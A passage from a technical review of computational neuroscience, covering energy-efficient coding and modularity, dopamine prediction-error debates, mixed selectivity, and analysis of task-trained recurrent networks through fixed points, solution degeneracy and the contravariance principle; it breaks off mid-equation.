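A neuron's mean squared activity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Here the variance is 1/3 and the mean equals the offset of 1, so the two neurons have a total mean squared activity of $2(1/3 + 1) = 2.67$.

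Rotating the code by 45 degrees before adding the offsets gives neurons that follow $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. Their variances are still 1/3. But the first neuron falls to $-\sqrt{2}$ when $x$ and $y$ are both −1, so it needs an offset of $\sqrt{2}$. The second neuron needs the same offset because it falls to $-\sqrt{2}$ when $x$ is −1 and $y$ is 1. The total mean squared activity rises to $2(1/3 + 2) = 4.67$.

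Now suppose that extreme values never coincide, and that the data uniformly fill the diamond $|x| + |y| \le 1$. Each variable still reaches −1 on its own, so the modular neurons still need offsets of 1, but the rotated neurons never fall below $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The order of the costs reverses:

| Joint range of $x$ and $y$ | One variable per neuron | Neurons rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Square | $2(1/3 + 1) = 2.67$ | $2(1/3 + 2) = 4.67$ |
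| Diamond | $2(1/6 + 1) = 2.33$ | $2(1/6 + 1/2) = 1.33$ |

The same reasoning applies to any neuron that mixes two uncorrelated variables. If the mixed neuron needs an offset $b$, and two separate neurons with the same weights would need offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$, mixing saves energy when $b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$. When both variables can take the values that require the largest offsets at the same time, $b = b_1 + b_2$, and mixing always uses more energy.

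In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) turned this into an exact condition for linear networks that must reproduce their input using the least energy. They calculate an ellipse from the lowest value of each variable and the correlations between variables. The best code is modular if and only if the convex hull of the data, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points, encloses that ellipse. In the example above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square encloses it, but the diamond does not, because its sides come within 0.71 of the centre. Trimming the square's corners equally makes no difference until the cuts reach the circle, at which point the shape is a regular octagon. In one of their datasets, removing a single point switched the best code from modular to mixed.

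Earlier theory had derived modular codes only for statistically independent variables. The new condition allows variables to be correlated, as long as enough of their extreme combinations still occur. Nonlinear networks followed the same trend in simulations. They mixed variables much more when extreme combinations were removed from the data than when the variables were correlated but those combinations remained.

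This may resolve a disagreement about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fire at positions forming a hexagonal lattice. Butler and colleagues reported in 2019 that rewards rotated the lattice but the cells still responded only to position. In the same year, Boccara and colleagues found that the lattice warped towards the rewards, so the cells responded to both position and reward. Boccara's team kept the possible reward sites fixed for the day, which ruled out many combinations of position and reward. Butler's animals spent some periods foraging for randomly placed rewards, so every combination could occur, though some were much more common. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to report their own position and their displacement from a reward. The networks mixed the two variables in the same neurons only when every room in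 training had fixed reward sites. Otherwise, they kept them in separate neurons. This account fits both experiments, but their results were published before it was proposed. An experimenter could test it by adding a few random-reward sessions to Boccara's design.

The theory also assumes that the code loses no information, which gives very rare events surprising influence because a single extreme point can set a neuron's offset. When Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, the best code ignored very improbable points.

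### When every optimal code has the same neurons

Showing that one modular code beats one rotated code doesn't rule out some third code that is just as good. Dorrell and colleagues take up this question in *Convex Efficient Coding*. They consider populations with nonnegative activity $z_i$ in condition $i$ from which a linear readout $W$ must recover some targets $y_i$. With $\lambda$ as the price of readout weights relative to activity, they minimise

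$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Wz_i = y_i,\; z_i \ge 0.$$

This problem is hard to analyse directly. Exchanging the tuning of two neurons gives an equally good solution, but averaging the two solutions makes those neurons identical, so they can no longer encode two variables. Optimising over the similarity matrix $K$ avoids this difficulty, as Sengupta and colleagues showed in 2018 for a particular model of place cells. The first term of the cost is the sum of the diagonal of $K$ divided by $N$, and the smallest possible readout weights also depend only on $K$. Exchanging the two neurons leaves $K$ unchanged, so the two solutions become one.

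The problem is convex in $K$ because the average of any two permitted matrices is also permitted, and its cost is at most the average of their costs. Any local minimum is therefore global. If the cost is strictly convex, only one $K$ is optimal, and all optimal populations are rotations or reflections of one another.

Theorem 2 of *Convex Efficient Coding* gives a condition under which nonnegativity rules out all of these except reordering the neurons. Let $\bar z$ be the vector of the neurons' mean rates. Choose a positive definite matrix $F$ whose diagonal entries are the squared means $\bar z_n^2$, and draw the ellipse

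$$E = \{\bar z + u : u^\top F^{-1}u = 1\}.$$

The diagonal of $F$ makes the ellipse $E$ just reach zero for each neuron. Suppose that, for at least one such $F$, the convex hull of the responses contains $E$ and a technical condition on where their boundaries touch also holds. Then any rotation or reflection that keeps every rate nonnegative only reorders the neurons.

In the example of the rat with the lamp, the two neurons had the responses (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10). The mean is (5, 5), and the square formed by the responses contains the circle of radius 5 around it, so every optimal code contains the same two neurons. If neither neuron's rate ever fell below half of the other's, all the responses would lie at least 26 degrees from both axes. Rotating the code by up to 26 degrees would then keep every rate nonnegative and change the tuning curves without changing the similarity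 matrix. Dorrell and colleagues show the same with place cells on a line. Two well-separated fields satisfy the condition, while two strongly overlapping ones can be rotated into different tuning curves.

They use the theorem to explain why grid cells come in modules, groups of cells whose lattices share one spacing. For two model grid cells from different modules, the theorem's condition held unless the frequency of one lattice was close to a whole-number multiple of the other. In a simple example of this exception, one signal is $\cos\theta$ and the other is $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. The second reaches its minimum only when the first is zero, so the two are never at their minimum together. Two corners of the joint range are therefore missing, as in the diamond, and mixing the signals in the same neurons is more efficient than separating them. The frequencies of real modules are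 not whole-number multiples of each other, and each module has its own cells, which is consistent with the theorem.

The similarity problem is convex only if there are more neurons than conditions, unless the best solution uses few neurons. Checking conditions of this type is often computationally intractable for large populations. Dorrell and colleagues proved that their condition is sufficient for unique tuning. As written, it is not necessary, though they conjecture that it may be. For example, two neurons with the responses (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) fail the condition because these points form a diamond too small to contain any permitted ellipse. Their tuning is still unique, because every rotation that does more than reorder the neurons makes one of the first two responses negative.

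### One channel or two

The same method yields a prediction about a single variable. Many neurons in the retina come in pairs, with an ON cell that fires more as the light gets brighter and an OFF cell that fires more as it gets darker. Splitting the range between two channels can save energy, but the brain doesn't do this for every variable.

Suppose that a variable $I$ is never negative, and that one ON neuron encodes all of it. Adding an OFF neuron for the lowest values lets the ON neuron start from a higher threshold and fire less. The price is that the OFF neuron fires whenever $I = 0$. If zero is common, this costs more than it saves. Dorrell and colleagues derived the point at which a single channel becomes better:

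$$\operatorname{Prob}(I = 0) > \frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote averages. Let $I$ be zero with probability $p$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Then $\langle I\rangle = (1-p)/2$ and $\langle I^2\rangle = (1-p)/3$, so the condition becomes $p > \tfrac{3}{4}(1-p)$, or $p > 3/7$. A feature that is absent more than about 43 percent of the time should have one channel, and a feature that is absent less often should have two. This fits the contrast between the retina, where activity is dense, and the cortex, where many features are rarely present. The exact threshold depends on the squared energy cost and the linear readout.

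### Two algorithms for one task

So far the constraints have settled how neurons represent something. Whittington and Dorrell also claim that constraints can decide which algorithm a network uses, and that tuning then reveals the choice. Their example comes from Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*. It is a twisted version of exclusive-or (XOR), a classic task that no linear readout of the inputs can solve. The network has to classify four points:

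| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| $(1, 1, \Delta)$ | $+1$ |
| $(1, -1, -\Delta)$ | $-1$ |
| $(-1, 1, -\Delta)$ | $-1$ |
| $(-1, -1, \Delta)$ | $+1$ |

The first two coordinates alone define an XOR problem. The third coordinate alone determines the answer, but its signal is weak if $\Delta$ is small. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no offsets can solve the task using only the third coordinate, with one kind of hidden unit for positive values and another for negative values. Each unit then responds to two of the four inputs. Alternatively, the network can use four kinds of hidden unit, each tuned to one input.

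Whittington and Dorrell worked out the smallest sum of squared weights for each solution. In the first, a hidden unit with input weight $\alpha$ and output weight $\beta$ has to satisfy $\alpha\beta\Delta = 1$. Its sum is smallest when $\alpha = \beta = 1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, which gives a total of $4/\Delta$ for the two units. In the second, each unit's weights point towards its own input, which has length $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$, and the total for the four units is $8/\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$. The two totals are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82. Below that value the four-unit solution has the smaller total (5.33 against 8 at $\Delta = 0.5$), and above it the two-unit solution does (4 against 4.62 at $\Delta = 1$).

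Jarvis and colleagues had found the same crossover but attributed it to learning speed. They calculated how fast gradient descent learns each solution, and in simulations a ReLU network with 128 hidden units behaved like whichever was faster. An experimenter who recorded the hidden units could therefore tell which algorithm a network had learned, but not whether energy or learning speed had selected it, because both explanations predict the same switch.

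Learning speed doesn't always lead to units that are this easy to interpret. In a larger task, Jarvis and colleagues trained networks to name the properties of objects, some of which depended on one of three contexts. The networks behaved as if they contained one pathway for the shared properties and three others, each active in two contexts. Each of these three also produced outputs for the wrong context, which the other pathways canceled. The tuning was orderly, but a unit's preferred contexts would have been a poor guide to what it contributed. More contexts and more layers strengthened the tendency to form pathways that were active in several contexts.

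The twisted XOR task also makes the inference easier than it is in a brain, because the two candidate algorithms are known in advance. Theorem 2 starts from an optimal solution and concludes that its tuning is unique. To infer the algorithm, a neuroscientist has to work back from the tuning to the task, and must also know that no other plausible task would produce the same tuning. This inference can fail, as Lehky and Sejnowski's shape-from-shading network shows, because it had units that looked like edge detectors.

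### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best-known success in reading an algorithm from single neurons, and one that Whittington and Dorrell cite, involves neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that their activity resembled a quantity from temporal-difference learning, an algorithm for learning to predict reward. The algorithm assigns a value $V(s)$ to each state $s$, an estimate of the future reward to expect from there, and at each step computes an error

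$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward received and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The algorithm then adds a fraction of $\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$. Suppose a tone always comes one step before a drop of juice worth 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. At first all values are zero, and the error is 1 when the juice arrives. After learning, the tone has a value of 1. An unexpected tone now produces an error of 0.9, the juice produces an error of $1 - 1 = 0$, and withholding the juice produces an error of −1. Dopamine neurons show this pattern. With training, their response moves from the reward to the cue, and their firing dips when an expected reward does not come.

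The agreement is also quantitative. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes monkeys doing a task with several steps, in which the neurons' responses closely followed the predicted error at each step. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* adds causal evidence from rats, in which very brief stimulation or inhibition of likely dopamine neurons was enough to restore learning. (Temporal-difference learning is a learning rule, which is the kind of algorithm that Whittington and Dorrell otherwise set aside. And the interpretation came from comparing the neurons with an existing algorithm, without any argument from energy or nonnegative rates.)

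Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) challenged this interpretation in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that animals look back from a reward to determine whether a cue preceded it more often than chance would predict. In their model, ANCCR, dopamine signals whether an event's cause is worth learning. The model reproduces many of the classic results, so they designed eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice.

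In one test, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest at first and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but the dopamine response grew in every animal. In another test, a first cue predicted a second cue, which predicted a reward, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Temporal-difference learning predicted that the mice would not learn, but they all did. Jeong and colleagues reported that all eleven tests favoured their model, but acknowledged that temporal-difference models in general are "currently unfalsifiable" because they can make almost any assumption about which states the animal distinguishes. Their results therefore count against temporal-difference models that make the usual assumptions.

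Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended temporal-difference learning. Their mice learned that one odour led to water 75 percent of the time. The experimenters then added extra rewards, which came without warning in one group and after a different odour in the other. The original odour preceded half of all rewards in both groups, so a measure based on what preceded each reward doesn't distinguish them. The dopamine response to that odour fell sharply in the group with unannounced rewards but only slightly in the other.

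Temporal-difference learning explained this only when the model had suitable states for the time between trials. A model without such states predicted no change in either group, and one that timed the interval perfectly predicted a drop in both. The best model had two states, one for when the next trial was some way off and one for when it could start at any moment. To show that they had not simply chosen convenient states, Qian and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same odours and rewards using the temporal-difference error. The networks matched the data and developed similar internal states without being given them, which partly answers the complaint about flexibility.

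The other side has since replied with its own assumption about representation. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that mice may treat two odours that lead to the same reward as partly the same cue. Every cued reward would then follow some version of the original cue, which would protect the association even in a model that learns by looking back from rewards to earlier cues. Other results still challenge the standard account. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that dopamine responses to a cue appeared after about 25 trials with omitted rewards, but the dip for a missing reward took about 107. Standard temporal-difference models predict that the two develop together, though the paper grants that a modified model might fit. The simplest version of the theory also requires that stimulating dopamine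 neurons during learning add value to the preceding cues. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), stimulation did not do this in rats, though they did learn which event followed which.

Few neurons have tuning as clear as these do. Their tuning ruled out many possible algorithms and made precise experiments possible, but after nearly three decades researchers still can't tell from it whether the animal predicts forwards or looks back for causes. Each theory combines a learning rule with a guess about how the animal represents cues and time, and when the rule doesn't fit the data, changing the guess can often make it fit.

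### Mixed selectivity and the population view

In many brain areas, neurons are harder to label than dopamine neurons or grid cells. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of variables, are useful because they let a simple readout compute more. For example, suppose $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and a downstream neuron should respond only when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ does this, because if each alone gives 1, both together give 2. But if another neuron fires only when both are 1, its response is $xy$, and the readout can compute $x + y - 2xy$. The mixing has to be nonlinear, because a neuron that follows $x + y$ adds nothing the readout couldn't already compute.

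*Two views on the cognitive brain* (Barack and Krakauer, 2021) argues that cognition can be explained at the level of algorithms only by how a whole population's activity moves through its space of possible states, not by particular neurons and their connections. On this view, it would hardly matter whether any single neuron has a readable tuning curve.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues accept that nonlinear readouts probably explain much of the mixing in areas such as the cerebellum, but they offer two other explanations. Mixing saves energy when two variables have a restricted joint range, whatever the readout computes. Apparent mixing can also come from a variable that the experimenter didn't measure. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each of its neurons followed just one object. When they left one object out of the analysis, neurons that followed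 it seemed to follow both of the others. Some mixing is real, however. Some cells in the entorhinal cortex combine position with velocity, which is what a circuit needs to update its estimate of position as the animal moves.

Whittington and Dorrell reply to the population view with an example from the same region. When a rodent explores a flat arena, principal component analysis gives very similar pictures for its place cells and its grid cells, although theorists assign them different jobs: memory for place cells, and a reusable description of space for grid cells. The tuning of single cells, however, clearly differs between the two types. Whittington and Dorrell admit that this example is "slightly a straw man", because other population analyses, such as comparing activity across environments, would also reveal a difference. They claim that tuning further constrains the algorithm, which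 is compatible with much of the population view. In their own XOR example, for instance, each of the four units in the solution is tuned to a combination of inputs, so the units are mixed with respect to the coordinates but still easy to interpret.

A more serious difficulty is that the whole argument depends on the circuit being close to optimal for a task and a set of costs the theorist has specified. Evolution and learning could have stopped at good enough, and the brain's real energy cost is unknown. Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated", since testing it requires knowing both what a circuit computes and how. They concede that researchers studying vision often don't know the algorithm or even the task. Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampal region and the prefrontal cortex, where experimenters can set tasks with a simple structure and say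 exactly what the animal has to keep track of.

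## Training networks as candidates and finding out how they work

Dopamine researchers could compare their recordings with an existing algorithm. When nobody knows which algorithm to expect, researchers often train an artificial network on the animal's task and then work out how the network solves it. Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, point out that training specifies what a network should output but not how to produce it, so the network can develop a mechanism that the modeller hadn't thought of. That mechanism is a candidate for the one in the brain.

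### From a task to a prediction

The modeller first represents the stimuli and correct responses as numbers. Suppose a monkey receives two stimuli several seconds apart and reports which was stronger. The network's input could be two pulses separated by a gap, with the height of each pulse representing the strength of the corresponding stimulus. Its target output would be +1 if the second pulse is higher and −1 if it is lower.

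The next choices are the architecture and the costs, meaning any penalties in the loss. Song and colleagues wanted networks that were closer to the cortex, where each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets (Dale's principle) and excitatory neurons outnumber inhibitory ones by about four to one. They wrote the recurrent weights as

$$W_{\text{rec}} = W^{+}D,$$

where $W^{+}$ has no negative entries and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{rec}}$ holds the outgoing weights of unit $j$, so a −1 in that position of $D$ makes the whole unit inhibitory. Setting chosen entries of $W^{+}$ to zero removes connections that the anatomy rules out.

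The modeller then trains many networks from different random starting weights, sets aside those that fail the task, and analyses the rest. Finally, the modeller derives a prediction about the brain that wasn't built into the model, such as how neurons should behave when the gap is longer than usual. Song and colleagues warn that the solution depends strongly on the constraints and penalties, so choosing them influences the mechanism even when the modeller doesn't specify one.

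### Parietal neurons and eye position

David Zipser and Richard Andersen used this approach in 1988 to model area 7a, a region of the monkey's parietal cortex. Damage to the posterior parietal cortex leaves monkeys and people able to see but unable to reach accurately for what they see. Reaching for an object requires knowing where it is relative to the body, but its image on the retina moves whenever the eyes do. If the head is still, the object's position relative to the head is its retinal position plus the eye position. For example, if the eyes point 20 degrees left and an object appears 10 degrees right of the point of gaze, the object is 10 degrees left of straight ahead.

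Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, describe the recordings behind the model. A monkey with its head fixed looked at one of nine points while a stimulus flashed at the same place on its retina each time. One cell responded when the monkey looked 20 degrees up or left, responded less when it looked straight ahead, and was silent when it looked 20 degrees down or right. The cell's receptive field stayed in the same place on the retina, and only the strength of its response changed. Andersen and Zipser described such cells by a product,

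$$A = G(e_x, e_y)\,W(r_x, r_y),$$

where $W$ is the response to a stimulus at retinal position $(r_x, r_y)$ and $G$ is a gain that depends on the eye position $(e_x, e_y)$. They never found a cell that preferred one location relative to the head at every eye position. Only the population as a whole specified that location.

*The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation* (Zipser, 1989) describes a network with one hidden layer that was trained to compute the location of a visual stimulus relative to the head. Its inputs imitated recorded visual neurons and eye-position neurons. After training, the hidden units had receptive fields fixed on the retina and gains that varied with eye position, like the neurons in area 7a, although the training had not required this particular code.

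How closely the hidden units matched the neurons depended on the network's output format, a choice that had little to do with the monkey. In one version, the activity of each output unit rose or fell steadily with the object's location, and in another, each output unit preferred one location. A plot of the visual response against eye position formed a tilted plane, or at least rose steadily, in 78 percent of hidden units in the first version and 36 percent in the second, compared with 55 percent of the neurons. Some of the resemblance also appeared without training, since three of the most complex receptive fields that Zipser showed belonged to hidden units with random weights. In *Modeling cortical computation*, Zipser estimated that the hidden units could account in detail for about half the neurons in the area.

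Zipser also trained a network with only two hidden units to reproduce the image of a spot. The hidden units encoded the spot's location along two perpendicular axes. When he repeated the training from other starting weights, the axes were still perpendicular but rotated by an arbitrary angle. This is the rotation problem again, so the network cannot be used to predict any one neuron's preferred axis.

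### Finding fixed points

The hidden units in the parietal model respond only to the current input. The state of a recurrent network also depends on its past, so tuning curves leave out much of what it does. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed analysing such networks through their fixed points, the states that don't change while the input is constant.

With the input held constant, the network turns each state into the next by some function, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$, and a fixed point satisfies $F(h) = h$. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost like a linear system, which is much easier to understand. The analysis has five steps:

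1. Run the network on its task and pick many of the states it passes through.
2. Starting from each of them, adjust the state, leaving the weights alone, so as to minimise
$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h) - h\rVert^2.$$
This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, so it is zero only at a fixed point. (Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where the velocity takes the place of $F(h)-h$.)
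3. Keep the points where $q$ is practically zero, and merge duplicates.
4. At each fixed point $h^*$, calculate the Jacobian matrix $J_{ij} = \partial F_i/\partial h_j$. A small displacement $\delta$ from the fixed point becomes approximately $J\delta$ one step later.
5. Find the eigenvalues of $J$. Displacements shrink along directions whose eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value, and grow along directions where it is larger. An eigenvalue close to 1 means that a displacement persists, as a memory requires. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state rotates around the fixed point.

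A single unit with the update $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the input, shows how this works. Without input, its fixed points are 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The Jacobian is the slope $2(1-h^2)$, which is 0.17 at the outer points and 2 at zero. The outer points are therefore attractors, which draw in nearby states, while zero is unstable and nearby states move away from it. Running the unit from 0.1 would take it to 0.96, but minimising $q$ from 0.1 leads to the unstable point at 0. This is why the search minimises $q$ instead of running the network until it settles.

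This unit can store one bit. If it is at −0.96 and receives a pulse of 2, its next states are 0.08, 0.17, 0.32, 0.57 and 0.81, and it settles at 0.96. A pulse of 1.8 only brings it to −0.11, and it falls back to −0.96. A pulse changes the stored bit only if it moves the unit past the unstable point at zero.

### The three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units that had learned to store three bits. The network had three inputs, each of which was usually zero but sometimes delivered a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. Engineers call a device that stores one bit in this way a flip-flop. Three bits have $2^3 = 8$ combinations, so the network needed eight stable states.

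The search started from 600 states that the network passed through while switching between memories, and it found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination. Sixteen were saddles, which draw states in along every direction but one and push them away along that one. The last two each had four unstable directions and served no obvious purpose.

To find out whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of the input pulse for one transition from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle before returning to the old memory, until a slightly larger pulse sent it to the new one. The saddle therefore plays the same role as the unstable point at zero in the one-unit memory.

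The list of fixed points also excludes a simple guess about the mechanism. Three copies of the one-unit memory, side by side, would have $3^3 = 27$ fixed points, of which 8 would be attractors, 12 would have one unstable direction, 6 would have two and 1 would have three. The trained network has a different set, with more than one saddle between some pairs of memories. (The search could have missed points far from the states the network normally visits, but that would not explain the extra saddles.)

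Many networks work without exact fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to report the average of the last two input pulses, which requires remembering two numbers that can take any value. The network stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where $q$ is small but usually not zero. The state drifts along the sheet, but too slowly to matter within a trial. To check this account, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a series of linear systems, one for each nearby slow point. These systems reproduced the network's responses to new pulses with small errors.

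Fixed points can explain activity that stays well away from them. A third network produced sine waves at any of 51 frequencies, depending on its input. Each frequency had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions in which the state rotated at almost exactly the required frequency. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026) applied the same method to a network that switches between rhythms. At one fixed point, the unstable eigenvalues had an absolute value of 1.008 and turned the state by about 10 degrees per millisecond, or 27.7 cycles per second. When the network ran freely from its average activity in that rhythm, it oscillated at 26.6 cycles per second.

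### Different networks for the same task

This explains how one network works, but another network trained on the same task may work differently. Researchers call this solution degeneracy. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which networks trained with identical settings developed qualitatively different solutions.

Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks, and all of them learned to switch between four rhythms. In most networks, the units most active in the slowest rhythm were largely separate from those most active in the other three. The overlap between the two fastest rhythms varied more. The correlation between units' amplitudes in the two rhythms ranged from 0.46 to 0.92, so some networks used nearly the same units for both and others used partly different ones. The networks also differed in how they switched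 between a given pair of rhythms. Yamaguti and Nakamura did their detailed fixed-point analysis of switching on one network, chosen because its two fastest rhythms shared most of their units. The analysis shows how a network can change rhythm without changing units, but not how often networks do so.

Ordinary training may also miss whole classes of solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier ones. The later networks still solved the tasks, but they stored information in patterns of activity that changed over time rather than in attractors or slow points. Some of them did better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions not seen in training. So if a hundred ordinary runs all ended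 in attractors, that would show that ordinary training tends to find them, but not that the task requires them.

### What makes solutions more alike

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how much networks differ and what the differences depend on. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: flip-flop memory, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves, and path integration. They typically trained 50 networks of 128 units from different starting weights until the loss had almost stopped falling. They then compared the networks at three levels.

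For behaviour, they doubled the delay or the length of the trial and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' losses under these new conditions. For dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis, which compares the rules by which two networks' activity moves from one moment to the next, and averaged the distance over all pairs. For weights, they calculated

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_{P}\,\lVert W_1 - P^\top W_2 P\rVert_F,$$

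where $P$ runs over all ways of renumbering the units and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units have a distance of zero. The two linear circuits that gave identical outputs earlier, one with an inhibitory connection of −0.4 and one without, have a distance of 0.4.

Huang and colleagues then varied four things. First, they made the tasks harder, mainly by adding independent channels, so that a five-bit flip-flop, for example, needs 32 stable states instead of 8. In the comparison task, they also tried a longer delay and an extra output for the size of the difference. Second, they varied the strength of feature learning, which is how far training moves a network's internal responses from their random starting values. Third, they varied the number of units. Fourth, they added what they call structural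 regularisation, penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weight matrices. The table shows how each change affected the differences between networks.

| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour under new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| More units | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
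| Structural regularisation | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Networks' dynamics can become more alike while their weights become less alike. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks pushed the weights further from their starting values. When networks start with different random weights, larger changes can leave those weights further apart, even if the networks learn to do the same thing. With weak feature learning, the weights stay near their starting values, but each network relies on its own random responses, so the dynamics differ.

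Stronger feature learning made the networks less consistent under new conditions and worse on average, which Huang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Similar dynamics during the trained task therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour outside it. Larger networks were reliably more alike only when Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant. In the standard set-up, adding units weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics differ more.

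The conclusions also depend on the measure. When Huang and colleagues compared the networks' representations instead of their dynamics, the four factors did not have the same effects. A smaller average distance also doesn't show that the networks share a single mechanism. The study treated all networks with a similar loss as equivalent and left tasks with several qualitatively distinct solutions to future work.

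### The contravariance principle

The result for harder tasks is relevant to the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins (2021) argue for in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. The principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions among networks of a given size, so any two solutions will be more alike. If this is right, a network trained on a hard enough task should come to resemble the brain, because few solutions are available to either. It would also be a reason to avoid the simplified tasks common in laboratories, since an easy task can have many solutions that the brain doesn't use.

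Huang and colleagues present their findings as an empirical validation of the principle. The findings support it for dynamics and for behaviour under new conditions, but the weights showed the opposite trend, so a harder task does not help predict a wiring diagram. The networks also had a common architecture and training method, which a brain does not share. The principle concerns all the solutions that exist, whereas an experiment samples only those that training reaches. The networks that had to differ from their predecessors show how different those two sets can be.

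In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the principle, mainly for feedforward networks. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear map with an offset converts one network's activity into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match up to scale. Suppose one network has ReLU units for $x$ and $y$, and another has them for $x+y$ and $x-y$. Before rectification, a linear map converts one pair into the other. After rectification, the first network's responses bend along the lines $x=0$ and $y=0$, and the second network's bend along the two diagonals. A linear map can't move these bends, so it can no longer convert one pair into the other. Therefore, if two networks are weakly aligned before rectification in two successive layers, the units that matter for the task must match one to one.

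A task's difficulty for a layer is defined as $m$, the smallest number of nonlinear units a network needs in that layer to solve the task. If the layer has $d$ units, at least a fraction $m/d$ of them must match. For example, if a task needs 60 units in a layer of 100, at least 60 percent of them must match. According to a further theorem, weak alignment between two networks at the last layer alone is enough for the units in earlier layers to match too, apart from rare exceptions. This theorem requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit in a layer duplicates what the others do.

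Yamins and Nayebi conclude that resemblance between brains and trained networks is probably inevitable on hard tasks. This conclusion depends on whether brains are anywhere near minimal and whether learning avoids the exceptional cases, which they call open questions. Braun and colleagues' altered digit-recognition networks, some of which contained duplicated units, show how much networks that do the same task can differ internally when they aren't minimal.

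They also say their theory predicts the results of Huang and colleagues, because networks can carry out the same computation with different weights if their units are reordered or rescaled, or if some units are redundant or unused. But the weight distance already allows for reordering, and the tanh units in those networks can change sign but can't be rescaled. Redundant units might still account for the differences, but nobody has shown that networks trained on harder tasks have more of them.

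### How far learning reshapes the connections

Random starting weights produce a variety of networks, but nobody chooses what the variety consists of. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, propose varying a single number $\gamma$ that sets how far learning changes the recurrent connections. It enters through the readout,

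$$y(t) = \frac{1}{\gamma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\,\phi_i(t),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $V_i$ its readout weight and $N$ the number of units. Suppose that $N = 10{,}000$ and that activities and weights are about 1 in size. If they are unrelated, the positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum is about $\sqrt{N} = 100$, so the output is about $0.01/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.01$ that is already about 1, and the network can do its task by adjusting the readout and leaving its recurrent connections random. With $\gamma = 1$ the sum has to be a hundred times larger, which requires activity that lines up with the readout weights, and training has to reshape the recurrent connections to produce it.

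For very large networks, Clark and colleagues derived what the population as a whole will do. They describe its activity by $C(t,t')$, the product of each unit's activity at times $t$ and $t'$, averaged over units. When the network fits its target closely, $C$ minimises

$$S(C) = S_{\text{random}}(C) + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\left(C^{-1}C_y\right),$$

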